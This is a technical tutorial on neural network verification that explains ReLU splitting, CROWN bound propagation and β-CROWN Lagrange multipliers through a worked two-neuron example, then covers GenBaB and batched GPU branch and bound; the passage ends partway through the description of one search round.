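# Lagrange multipliers for ReLU splits and cutting planes in neural network verification

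## Neural network verification by splitting ReLU neurons

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given set, whereas testing can only sample the set. The usual example is robustness, where the verifier must prove that no combination of small pixel changes to a given picture alters an image classifier's label. Engineers have also used such proofs on networks for aircraft control and networks inside an operating system.

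Much of the research concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Verifiers designed to reach a definite answer split the problem into cases. They assume that a neuron is on, then that it is off, and bound the network's output in each case. Two methods have greatly reduced the computation this takes. β-CROWN, introduced in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), attaches a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative number that the verifier can choose, to each such assumption. GCP-CROWN, introduced in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), does the same for cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the approximation of the network. Both methods tune their multipliers on a GPU, and both fix a flaw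 that an older, fast bounding technique had after a case split.

### The problem as a minimum

A ReLU neuron first forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant. This sum is its pre-activation v. Its post-activation is v̂ = max(0, v), which goes on to the next layer, and the last layer is a plain weighted sum. For robustness, let f(x) be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. The rival cannot win anywhere in the input set C if

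min f(x) ≥ 0, taken over all x in C.

C is normally a box in which each coordinate of x differs from a reference input x₀ by at most ε. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) showed how to write any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs as a few extra layers, so that whether the property holds depends only on the sign of a single output. If the minimum of this output over C is positive, the property holds by that margin. If it is negative, the minimising input is a counterexample.

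Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so most verifiers compute a lower bound on it instead. A bound of zero or more proves the property, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it decides every instance given enough time.

A network with two neurons is enough to follow the whole argument:

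f(x) = 1.6 + ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

The pre-activations are v₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and v₂ = x₁ − x₂. The minimum of f is 0.1, at x = (0.5, −1), where v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1.5, so the property f(x) ≥ 0 holds by a small margin. The difficulty is proving it with a procedure that would also work on networks with thousands of neurons.

### Replacing a ReLU by a triangle

Everything in such a network is linear except the bend in each ReLU at zero. Given bounds l ≤ v ≤ u on a neuron's pre-activation, the neuron is always active if l ≥ 0, so v̂ = v, and always inactive if u ≤ 0, so v̂ = 0. Only neurons with l < 0 < u are difficult to handle, because their state depends on the input. The literature calls these neurons unstable.

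Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, relaxed each unstable neuron to the smallest convex region that contains its bent graph. Three inequalities describe the region:

v̂ ≥ 0, v̂ ≥ v, v̂ ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

In the plane, this is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). When every unstable ReLU is relaxed this way, the network and the input box form a linear program (the minimisation of a linear function under linear inequalities), which standard solvers can solve. The optimum is a sound lower bound on f because the relaxation keeps every true state of the network and only adds others.

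The quality of the bound depends heavily on l and u, which are called the intermediate bounds. The triangle has area −lu/2, so halving l and u reduces the area to a quarter. The verifier needs the intermediate bounds before it can write down the relaxation. The crudest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which propagates the input ranges forward one layer at a time. In the running network it gives −3 ≤ v₁ ≤ 3 and −2 ≤ v₂ ≤ 2, so both neurons are unstable. These ranges are exact because both neurons take the inputs directly.

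In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to solve this triangle relaxation exactly for ReLU networks trained on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between what fast verifiers could prove and what attacks could break. The looseness therefore came mostly from the relaxation itself, and a faster or more exact solver would not remove it.

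### The backward pass and the slope α

Getting the bound with a linear programming solver takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which instead works backwards from the output to produce a linear function of the input that lies below f everywhere in the box.

At the output, f is a weighted sum of the last layer's post-activations. Take one of them, v̂, with weight w. If w is positive, a lower bound on f needs a lower bound on v̂. If w is negative, it needs an upper bound. For an unstable neuron the two are

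v̂ ≥ αv, for any α between 0 and 1, and v̂ ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

The second line is the upper edge of the triangle. The first holds for every permitted α: when v is positive, αv is at most v, and when v is negative, αv is at most zero. After this replacement the bound on f is linear in the pre-activations v of that layer. Each of those is a weighted sum of the post-activations one layer further back, so the verifier substitutes the sums and repeats the step. At the input it holds an expression a·x + c, and the minimum of that over the box has a closed form,

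a·x₀ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

All of this is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. The CROWN paper reports that even on a single CPU core, a network with over 10,000 neurons took about a minute. It also notes that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could need several hours for 300 neurons, though Reluplex was solving a much harder problem. The same pass computes the intermediate bounds by treating each hidden neuron in turn as the output.

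CROWN chose the slopes α by a quick rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treated them as free parameters and tuned them by gradient ascent on the bound. The tuning can stop before it converges, because every α in [0, 1] gives a sound bound and tuning only affects how tight it is. With fixed intermediate bounds and no splits, the best slopes reach the optimum of the linear program.

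In the running network, neuron 1 has weight +1 and takes the lower line αv₁. Neuron 2 has weight −1 and takes the upper line, which for l = −2 and u = 2 is v₂/2 + 1. Hence

f(x) ≥ 1.6 + α(2x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 0.6 + (2α − 0.5)x₁ + (α + 0.5)x₂,

and the minimum over the box is 0.6 − |2α − 0.5| − |α + 0.5|. It is largest at α = 0.25, where the coefficient of x₁ vanishes and the bound comes to −0.15. No other slope does better. The verifier has a true property in front of it and cannot prove it from the relaxation alone.

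### Branch and bound

The remedy is to split an unstable neuron, which makes two copies of the problem, one with the added condition v ≥ 0 and one with v ≤ 0. Each condition is called a split constraint, and each copy is a subproblem. The chosen neuron is linear within each subproblem, so it no longer needs a triangle relaxation. Together the subproblems cover every input, so the smaller of their lower bounds is a lower bound for the original problem. A subproblem is closed if its lower bound is at least zero. The verifier splits the others again on different neurons, producing a tree of subproblems. It stops when every subproblem is closed or when it finds an input with f(x) < 0. The tree can have 2ᴺ leaves for N unstable neurons, which is why good bounds near the root are so important.

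This is branch and bound, an old method from combinatorial optimisation. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) recast existing verifiers as special cases of it. These included Reluplex and Ehlers' tool Planet, which came from logical satisfiability solving and looked rather different. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers still combine case splits with bound propagation.

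The bounding step has changed since the early verifiers, which solved a linear program at every node. Planet ran one before each branching decision to check whether the states chosen so far were compatible, and could run two more for every neuron to tighten l and u. BaBSR, the verifier of Bunel and colleagues, called a commercial solver on each new subproblem. With slopes set by rule, the backward pass gives much weaker bounds than a linear program. A split constraint is also a linear inequality in the program's variables, so the solver can add it as one more row and enforce it during minimisation. If a set of splits contradict one another, the solver detects that the subproblem is empty.

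Linear programs take longer to solve as the network grows, and the solvers run on CPUs and are hard to parallelise on a GPU. Bunel and colleagues named this as a bottleneck of their approach and kept their test networks fairly small, partly so that it would not obscure the effects they wanted to measure. Even the smallest of the three networks in Xu and colleagues' later experiments has 3,172 ReLUs.

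### What the backward pass loses at a split

Replacing the linear program with the backward pass can make the bounds worse after a split. In the running example, the verifier splits neuron 1 and keeps the triangle relaxation for neuron 2. It sets v̂₁ = v₁ in the active case and v̂₁ = 0 in the inactive case, then runs the backward pass as before. The bounds are −2.4 and −0.4, both worse than the −0.15 at the root.

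This happens because the backward pass uses the neuron's simpler form after the split but drops the condition under which that form is correct. Its last step therefore still minimises over the whole box. In the active case, the minimum falls at x = (−1, −1), where v₁ = −3, although the subproblem should contain only inputs with v₁ ≥ 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that the method bounds each neuron independently and cannot propagate split constraints.

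Splitting neuron 1 even loosens the bound when the verifier does not use the split constraint. The neuron's weight in f is positive, so the root uses the line αv₁ with a free slope α. Fixing the neuron as active in effect forces α = 1, and fixing it as inactive forces α = 0, so neither child can use the better slope, α = 0.25. The verifier can carry the root's bound of −0.15 over to both children, because a bound that holds on the whole box holds on every part of it, but this only prevents the bound from getting worse.

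Splitting neuron 2 as well leaves no relaxation anywhere. Each of the four leaves is a linear function, and three of them still fail.

| Subproblem | Linear bound from the backward pass | Its minimum over the box | True minimum of f in the subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root, α = 0.25 | 0.6 + 0.75x₂ | −0.15 | 0.1 |
| v₁ ≥ 0 | 0.6 + 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ | −2.4 | 0.1 |
| v₁ ≤ 0 | 0.6 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | −0.4 | 0.1 |
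| v₁ ≥ 0, v₂ ≥ 0 | 1.6 + x₁ + 2x₂ | −1.4 | 0.1 |
| v₁ ≥ 0, v₂ ≤ 0 | 1.6 + 2x₁ + x₂ | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| v₁ ≤ 0, v₂ ≥ 0 | 1.6 − x₁ + x₂ | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| v₁ ≤ 0, v₂ ≤ 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

At this point no neuron is left to split, so branching cannot prove the property, even though it is true and the verifier has examined every case.

The order of the splits matters, though. If the verifier starts with neuron 2, it can prove the property without splitting neuron 1 or using any multiplier. When neuron 2 is inactive, f(x) ≥ 1.6 + αv₁, and α = 0 gives a lower bound of 1.6. When it is active, f(x) ≥ 1.6 + αv₁ − v₂ = 1.6 + (2α − 1)x₁ + (α + 1)x₂, and α = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.1, which is the exact minimum.

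This happens because neuron 2 has a negative weight. The root therefore had to use the upper edge of its triangle, which lies strictly above the ReLU between l and u, and splitting closes that gap. Dropping the constraint afterwards is harmless because −v₂ and 0 are both at least −ReLU(v₂) at every point of the box. For the same reason, in any network with a single hidden layer, it is enough to split only the neurons with negative output weights and tune the slopes of the others. This approach has no obvious counterpart in deeper networks, where the weight that reaches an early neuron in the backward pass depends on the slopes and splits in later layers, and its sign may change from one subproblem to the next. Verifiers instead choose the next neuron by heuristics, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) regards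 the scalability of the whole method as dependent on that choice. To be complete, however, a verifier must be able to finish even when its heuristic picks the wrong neurons.

### Fast-and-Complete and its linear programming check

Fast-and-Complete, a verifier built by Xu and colleagues, ran into this limit. It keeps a list of open subproblems and takes a few hundred at a time. It splits each in two, bounds all the halves in one batch on the GPU, and discards those with a bound of at least zero. In their experiments, it optimized the slopes for 100 gradient steps at the root and 10 after each split. The gradient also runs through the intermediate bounds l and u, which come from backward passes with their own slopes. This can make the final bound tighter than a linear program's, because a linear program has to keep l and u fixed to stay linear. (It doesn't help with the running network, whose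 intermediate bounds are already exact.) In practice these bounds were usually enough, and the verifier was about ten times as fast as those that solved linear programs throughout.

The same paper proves that branch and bound with these bounds alone is incomplete. Its counterexample is f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], which is zero everywhere. Splitting both neurons gives four leaves, two of which require both x ≥ 0 and x < 0, so no input satisfies them. The backward pass does not detect the contradiction and returns −1 for each of these two leaves, so the overall bound stays at −1.

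Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to a missing feasibility check and state a theorem that the procedure becomes complete once a linear program detects every empty leaf. The running example suggests that this check is not enough. Each of the network's four leaves contains one of the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so a feasibility check would rule out none of them and the bound would remain −1.4. Their proof assumes that the backward pass returns the exact minimum on any non-empty leaf, but the pass minimises over the whole box, and the leaf is only part of it.

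The algorithm that was run in practice avoids the problem because its linear programs compute bounds as well as check feasibility. The verifier keeps the slower linear programming solver for cases that the GPU could not finish. Once the list of open subproblems reaches a threshold, 12,000 in the experiments, the verifier passes them to the solver along with the tuned intermediate bounds. The linear program is exact on a fully split leaf. When the solver closes a subproblem, the verifier tries its parent next, and if the parent closes too, the verifier can discard all of the parent's descendants.

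### Lagrange multipliers and weak duality

There is a cheaper way to make a minimisation respect a constraint. Suppose the task is to minimise h(x) over the box C under the extra condition g(x) ≤ 0. Take any number β ≥ 0. Then:

- wherever g(x) ≤ 0 holds, βg(x) ≤ 0, so h(x) ≥ h(x) + βg(x);
- hence the constrained minimum of h is at least the minimum of h(x) + βg(x) over the whole of C.

The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, and the second line is weak duality. The condition moves from the list of constraints into the function. If h and g are linear, the remaining problem is to optimize a linear function over a box, and the closed form from the backward pass gives the optimum without a solver.

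The minimum of x over [−1, 1] subject to x ≥ 0 is 0. In the standard form g(x) ≤ 0, the condition has g(x) = −x, so with a multiplier β ≥ 0 the function to minimise is x − βx = (1 − β)x, whose minimum over the interval is −|1 − β|. With β = 0 the condition has no effect and the bound is −1. With β = 1 the bound is 0, which is exact. With β = 3 it is −2, which is worse than ignoring the condition but still a valid lower bound. A bad multiplier can waste effort but cannot produce a false proof. A split constraint has the same form, with g = −v when the neuron is active and g = v when it is inactive.

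## A Lagrange multiplier for each split neuron

β-CROWN adds a term of this kind, −βv or βv, to the bound for every split neuron. In a deep network v depends on the input through all the earlier layers, so the closed form for a box does not apply to the new term directly. Carrying such terms back to the input is what the backward pass does anyway, so the verifier can add the multiplier when the pass reaches the split neuron's layer, and then continue as before.

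### One step of the backward pass

Let the network have L layers, with weight matrices W⁽ⁱ⁾ and vectors of constants b⁽ⁱ⁾:

v⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾v̂⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ and v̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(v⁽ⁱ⁾), where v̂⁽⁰⁾ = x and f(x) = v⁽ᴸ⁾.

When the pass reaches layer i, the bound has the form f(x) ≥ A⁽ⁱ⁾v̂⁽ⁱ⁾ + constant, where A⁽ⁱ⁾ is a row of coefficients, one for each neuron in the layer. At the start, A⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ = W⁽ᴸ⁾ and the bound is an equality.

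The verifier first replaces each ReLU in the layer by a line. Put the slopes of these lines in a diagonal matrix D⁽ⁱ⁾ and their intercepts in a vector r⁽ⁱ⁾. Then

A⁽ⁱ⁾v̂⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾v⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾r⁽ⁱ⁾.

So far this is CROWN. To bring in the splits, Wang and colleagues define a second diagonal matrix, S⁽ⁱ⁾, whose entry is −1 for a neuron split as v ≥ 0, +1 for one split as v ≤ 0, and 0 for a neuron without a split. With these signs, every entry of S⁽ⁱ⁾v⁽ⁱ⁾ is zero or negative throughout the subproblem. If β⁽ⁱ⁾ is a vector of non-negative multipliers, the number β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾v⁽ⁱ⁾ is also zero or negative, and adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true:

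A⁽ⁱ⁾v̂⁽ⁱ⁾ ≥ (A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾)v⁽ⁱ⁾ + A⁽ⁱ⁾r⁽ⁱ⁾.

Each neuron's state determines its entries in the three objects.

| State of the neuron | Slope in D | Intercept in r | Sign in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always active (l ≥ 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always inactive (u ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, no split, coefficient in A at least 0 | α | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, no split, coefficient in A below 0 | u/(u − l) | −ul/(u − l) | 0 |
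| Split as v ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Split as v ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The verifier then substitutes v⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾v̂⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾, which leaves a bound in terms of the layer before. Written for the step from layer i + 1 to layer i, the new coefficients are

A⁽ⁱ⁾ = (A⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾D⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾)W⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾.

Each layer also adds a constant, A⁽ⁱ⁾r⁽ⁱ⁾ + (A⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ⁱ⁾ + β⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀS⁽ⁱ⁾)b⁽ⁱ⁾. The pass repeats the step until it reaches A⁽⁰⁾, the row of coefficients on x.

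The only difference from CROWN is the term βᵀS, which is added once per ReLU layer. For a fixed β, the computation has the same asymptotic complexity as CROWN. A multiplier added at a late layer affects every earlier layer, because it stays in A for the rest of the backward pass. The verifier picks the upper or lower line for an earlier neuron by the sign of its coefficient in A, which combines the objective and the constraint. If the verifier carried the two back separately, it would have to relax that neuron twice, and the sum of the two bounds would be looser or equal.

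### The exchange of minimum and maximum

Wang and colleagues write the derivation as a sequence of optimisation problems, which shows where the method gives something up. In one layer, let F(x, β) be the bound with the multiplier term included. The minimum under the layer's split constraints equals

min over x of (max over β ≥ 0 of F(x, β)).

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), which uses Lagrange multipliers in the same way for a different set of constraints, explains the inner maximum. If x satisfies the constraint, β = 0 gives the largest value, which leaves the objective unchanged. If x violates the constraint, the value grows without limit as β increases, so the outer minimum is never at such an x.

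In this order the verifier would need a separate β for each x, which is no easier than the original problem. β-CROWN exchanges the two operations and chooses a single β for all x. The exchange can only lower the value. For any particular x′ and β′,

min over x of F(x, β′) ≤ F(x′, β′) ≤ max over β ≥ 0 of F(x′, β),

and since this holds for every pair, the largest value of the left side is at most the smallest value of the right side. This is weak duality again, now with the multipliers as variables.

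The proof is by induction from the last hidden layer back to the input. It keeps a layer's split constraints until the pass has replaced that layer's ReLUs, because the replacement v̂ = v is correct only where v ≥ 0. It then drops each constraint and uses the multiplier instead. At the input, no split constraints remain and x ranges over the whole box.

*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) derives the same bound differently. It uses a single Lagrangian for the whole relaxed network, with the values of the hidden neurons as free variables. A linear function of a free variable has no finite minimum unless its coefficient is zero, so the derivation sets all those coefficients to zero, which gives the recursion for A. For convenience, it gives multipliers to every stable neuron, but only neurons that branching has split need one. If a neuron is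 already active on the whole box, the constraint v ≥ 0 usually excludes nothing.

### The bound at the input

Collecting the terms that contain β gives the main theorem of the β-CROWN paper. For a subproblem with input box C,

min f ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in C of (a + Pβ)ᵀx + qᵀβ + c.

Here β is the vector of all multipliers in the network. The pass would return the vector a and the number c if it used the same lines and no multipliers. Each split neuron has a column in P and an entry in q, which together define a linear function of x that replaces the neuron's pre-activation, with the sign from S. This function is exact for a neuron in the first layer. For a deeper neuron, it comes from passing through the earlier layers with the same slopes and intercepts as the rest of the bound.

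The inner minimum has a closed form. On a box of radius ε around x₀ it is

(a + Pβ)ᵀx₀ + qᵀβ + c − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This is CROWN's formula with a + Pβ in place of a. Balls in other norms work too. By Hölder's inequality the last term then uses the dual norm, so for a Euclidean ball it is ε times the Euclidean length of a + Pβ.

When the lines in the relaxation are fixed, a, P, q and c are constants, so for any single x, (a + Pβ)ᵀx + qᵀβ + c is a linear function of β. The bound is the minimum of these linear functions over x, so it is concave in β. Every local maximum is therefore global, and gradient ascent with suitable step sizes will find the maximum.

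Wang and colleagues state the concavity without this condition, although in their formulas D depends on A, which contains the multipliers of later layers. If tuning a late multiplier moves an earlier neuron's coefficient from 0.2 to −0.1, the verifier must replace that neuron's lower line with its upper line, and a, P, q and c all change. The argument for concavity applies only within a range of β where no such replacement happens. The problem does not arise in a network with a single hidden layer. It also does not arise in a fully split subproblem, the case that matters for completeness, because the verifier has no lines to choose there.

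### Why a poor multiplier is still sound

Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, regardless of concavity or convergence. For any such β, each step of the pass is an inequality that holds at every x in the subproblem, so the final linear function is a lower bound on f there. Its minimum over the box is at most its minimum over the subproblem, which is at most the minimum of f over the subproblem. The verifier can therefore stop tuning β at any time and use the current value.

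The linear function may lie above f outside the subproblem. This is harmless because another subproblem covers those inputs. It also means that bounds with multipliers can be stronger than any CROWN bound, since CROWN's function must lie below the relaxed network on the whole box.

When β = 0, the extra term disappears and the pass returns CROWN's bound. A verifier that starts tuning at β = 0 and keeps the best bound it finds therefore never does worse than one that ignores the constraints.

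### The running network with multipliers

In the running network, the verifier splits neuron 1 first and keeps the triangle relaxation for neuron 2. In the active subproblem the backward pass without multipliers gave 0.6 + 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, with a minimum of −2.4. Adding −βv₁ = −β(2x₁ + x₂) turns this into

0.6 + (1.5 − 2β)x₁ + (1.5 − β)x₂,

so a = (1.5, 1.5), the single column of P is (−2, −1), q = 0 and c = 0.6. The box has its centre at the origin and radius 1, so the bound is

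0.6 − |1.5 − 2β| − |1.5 − β|.

The bound rises from −2.4 at β = 0 to its maximum of −0.15 at β = 0.75, where the coefficient of x₁ is zero. In the inactive subproblem, the verifier adds βv₁ and gets the bound 0.6 − |2β − 0.5| − |β + 0.5|, which rises from −0.4 at β = 0 to its maximum of −0.15 at β = 0.25.

Other multipliers give looser bounds. In the active subproblem, the bound is −0.9 at β = 0.5, −2.4 at β = 2 (the same as without a multiplier), and −5.4 at β = 3. All three are valid because they are below 0.1, the true minimum of f in the subproblem. With β = 3, the linear function is 0.6 − 4.5x₁ − 1.5x₂. At x = (−1, −1) it equals 6.6, while f is only 1.6, but this input is outside the active subproblem because v₁ = −3 there.

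The multiplier has brought both subproblems back to the root's bound of −0.15, but splitting neuron 1 has not improved on it. The remaining looseness comes from the upper line for neuron 2, and no choice of β for neuron 1 can remove it. The verifier has to split neuron 2 as well, which gives the four leaves.

| Subproblem | β₁ | β₂ | Linear function | Bound | Bound with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
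| v₁ ≥ 0 | 0.75 | none | 0.6 + 0.75x₂ | −0.15 | −2.4 |
| v₁ ≤ 0 | 0.25 | none | 0.6 + 0.75x₂ | −0.15 | −0.4 |
| v₁ ≥ 0, v₂ ≥ 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 + 1.5x₂ | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| v₁ ≤ 0, v₂ ≥ 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 + 1.5x₂ | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| v₁ ≥ 0, v₂ ≤ 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| v₁ ≤ 0, v₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Every leaf now has a positive bound, which proves the property. Each bound also equals the true minimum of f in its leaf. Without multipliers, the same tree failed to prove the property. Splitting neuron 2 first would still have been better, but splitting neuron 1 first now adds only a few subproblems.

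Approximate multipliers can close a leaf. In the leaf where both neurons are active, with β₂ = 0, any β₁ between about 0.47 and 0.6 gives a bound of at least zero and closes the leaf. The smaller the true margin, the more accurately the multipliers must be tuned. If the property held with a margin of exactly zero, this leaf would require exact multipliers.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* points out that if a multiplier is still positive after optimisation, its constraint holds with equality at the minimum. The zeros in the column for β₂ fit this pattern. In the leaf with both neurons active, f has its minimum at (0.5, −1), where v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1.5. The constraint on neuron 1 stops f from going lower, so its multiplier is positive. The constraint v₂ ≥ 0 has slack, so a positive multiplier on it would only lower the bound.

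### How β relates to the slope α

The best multipliers for neuron 1, 0.75 and 0.25, are closely related to the root's best slope, α = 0.25. Take an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient w. Before the split, the backward pass replaces wv̂ by wαv. After an active split the slope is 1, and the multiplier changes the coefficient to w − β. The two agree when

β = w(1 − α).

After an inactive split, the slope is 0 and the coefficient is β, so setting β = wα recovers the old bound. Here w = 1, which explains both values. Splitting a neuron removes the freedom to choose its α, and the multiplier restores that freedom.

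If the coefficient w is negative, as for neuron 2, β = 0 is enough to match the parent's bound, because the split replaces the upper edge of the triangle with a line that is at least as tight everywhere between l and u. So in a network with one hidden layer, a subproblem with well-tuned multipliers never has a worse bound than its parent, whichever neuron the verifier splits. In deeper networks the same is true at the best α and β. Wang and colleagues prove that, with fixed intermediate bounds, the bound at these values equals the optimum of the linear program with split constraints, and a split can only shrink that program's feasible set.

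The multiplier also has a wider range than the slope. Since α lies between 0 and 1, the unsplit coefficient wα lies between 0 and w. On an active split, β has no upper limit, so w − β can be any number up to w, including negative ones. On an inactive split, the coefficient can exceed w, which would require a slope greater than 1.

These extra values matter when the subproblem really is easier than the whole box. A one-input network shows it:

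f(x) = 0.1·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1) − 1, with x between −1 and 1.

The second neuron is always active, so f(x) = 0.1·ReLU(x) + x, and its minimum over the interval is −1. If the verifier splits the first neuron as active, the true minimum of the subproblem is 0. The bound is the minimum of (1.1 − β)x over the interval, which is −|1.1 − β|. Only multipliers between 0 and 0.1 correspond to a permitted slope α, and the best of them gives −1. No permitted slope can give a better bound, because its line lies below the ReLU everywhere, so the bound must hold on the whole interval, where f reaches −1. With β = 1.1 the bound is 0, which is exact. The corresponding slope would be −10, and that line is invalid for negative x, but the subproblem excludes those values.

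The best β for one neuron generally depends on the slopes of the neurons that remain relaxed, and vice versa. *Closing the Loop* describes the verifier as tuning the multipliers and slopes together. The verifier can apply the same theorem to the intermediate bounds, with a separate set of slopes and multipliers.

### Splits at points other than zero

Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU because the function is linear on either side of it. A sigmoid or a sine has no such point, and the verifier may want to cut its input range at some other value p. The multiplier then needs a constant. The constraint v ≥ p has the standard form p − v ≤ 0, so the term to add is

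β(p − v) = −βv + βp.

For the constraint v ≤ p, the term is β(v − p) = βv − βp. In matrix form, the verifier adds βᵀS(v − p) instead of βᵀSv. The coefficients A follow the same recursion, and only the constant changes, by −βᵀSp.

Omitting the constant can make the bound false. For example, the minimum of −x over [−1, 1] subject to x ≤ 0.5 is −0.5. Setting β = 1 gives −x + x − 0.5 = −0.5, which matches. Without the constant the result would be 0, which is above the true minimum and so not a valid lower bound. For ReLU splits p is zero, so omitting the constant has no effect.

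*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses such splits in GenBaB, which extends the method to sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU), and to operations with two inputs, such as products. GenBaB divides the range [l, u] of a chosen neuron into [l, p] and [p, u], recomputes the linear relaxation on each part, and encodes the split with Lagrange multipliers, as β-CROWN does. An earlier workshop version, *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2023), could split the range into any number of parts.

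GenBaB splits the input to a nonlinear operation rather than the operation itself. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, one internal value goes into both a tanh and a product, so splitting that value once tightens the relaxation of both. For a product xy, the verifier can split either factor.

Shrinking the range of a curved function tightens its relaxation but does not make it exact, so a neuron may need several splits. A ReLU subproblem is linear once every neuron is split, but this guarantee does not hold for curved functions. Wang and colleagues had named this as a limit on extending their method, because branching remains possible for such functions but completeness is hard to guarantee. The bounds remain sound even without completeness.

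GenBaB chooses the p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines, which are drawn separately on [l, p] and [p, u]. For a ReLU, this area is zero at p = 0. For a product bounded by the planes that minimise the gap, the loss is proportional to the square of each factor's range, so the best split point is the middle. For a sine, the best point can be far from the middle. Searching for p during branch and bound would be slow, so GenBaB does it once per model for a grid of l and u values between −5 and 5 and stores the results in a table. Building the table took 49 seconds for the sigmoid models and about 13 minutes for the LSTMs.

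Choosing which neuron to split took more work than it does for ReLUs. A full backward pass for every candidate would take too long, and the usual ReLU heuristic, BaBSR, saves time by stopping the pass early and ignoring the remaining linear terms. GenBaB instead stores linear upper and lower bounds on each candidate neuron, as functions of the input, from the initial verification. To score a candidate, it recomputes the relaxation just after that neuron, then uses the stored bounds in place of the rest of the backward pass to the input.

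Shi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 1/255 and a time limit of 300 seconds. They first removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove and those where an attack found a counterexample, so the counts cover the harder cases. The table gives the number proved out of 100 for 4 × 100 networks (layers × neurons per layer).

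| Activation | No branching | BaBSR, split in the middle | New choice of neuron | New choice of neuron and of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Most of the gain comes from choosing the right neuron. The choice of p adds a noticeable amount for sine and GeLU and almost nothing for the S-shaped functions. All three versions with branching encode their splits the same way, so the comparison does not measure the contribution of the multipliers. The gains are smaller on some larger networks. With 500 neurons per layer, GenBaB proves 22 of the sine instances, compared with 4 without branching. On an older MNIST benchmark, there is no gain on one of the sigmoid networks, and Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds that are too loose for branching to overcome.

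The gains on vision transformers, image classifiers that multiply and divide internal values, should be interpreted with care. On the smallest one, the number of verified instances rises from 1 to 49, out of 67 that an attack could not break. Most of this gain comes from splitting the network's ReLUs, which alone brings the number to 47. The results are similar on a benchmark of 23 instances on the control of electric power plants. An attack finds a counterexample to one instance, and the verifier proves 16 of the other 22 without branching. ReLU splits with the new heuristic raise this to 21, and general splits prove the last one.

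## Branch and bound on a GPU with split multipliers

A backward pass with multipliers bounds one subproblem, and a hard property can produce hundreds of thousands of subproblems. Wang and colleagues therefore built a search that computes this bound for up to a few thousand subproblems at once. The search has the same outline as Fast-and-Complete but does not need a linear programming solver as a fallback.

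### One round of the search

The verifier first bounds the whole problem. There are no splits yet, so it tunes only the slopes α, and it also computes the intermediate bounds l and u of every hidden neuron. If the resulting bound is negative, the problem goes onto a list of open subproblems and the rounds begin. In each round the verifier:

1. takes up to n subproblems off the list;
2. chooses one unstable neuron in each and splits it, which gives up to 2n children;
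3. bounds all the children in one batch, with 20 gradient steps on their α and β;
4. discards every child whose bound is at least zero and puts the others back on the list.

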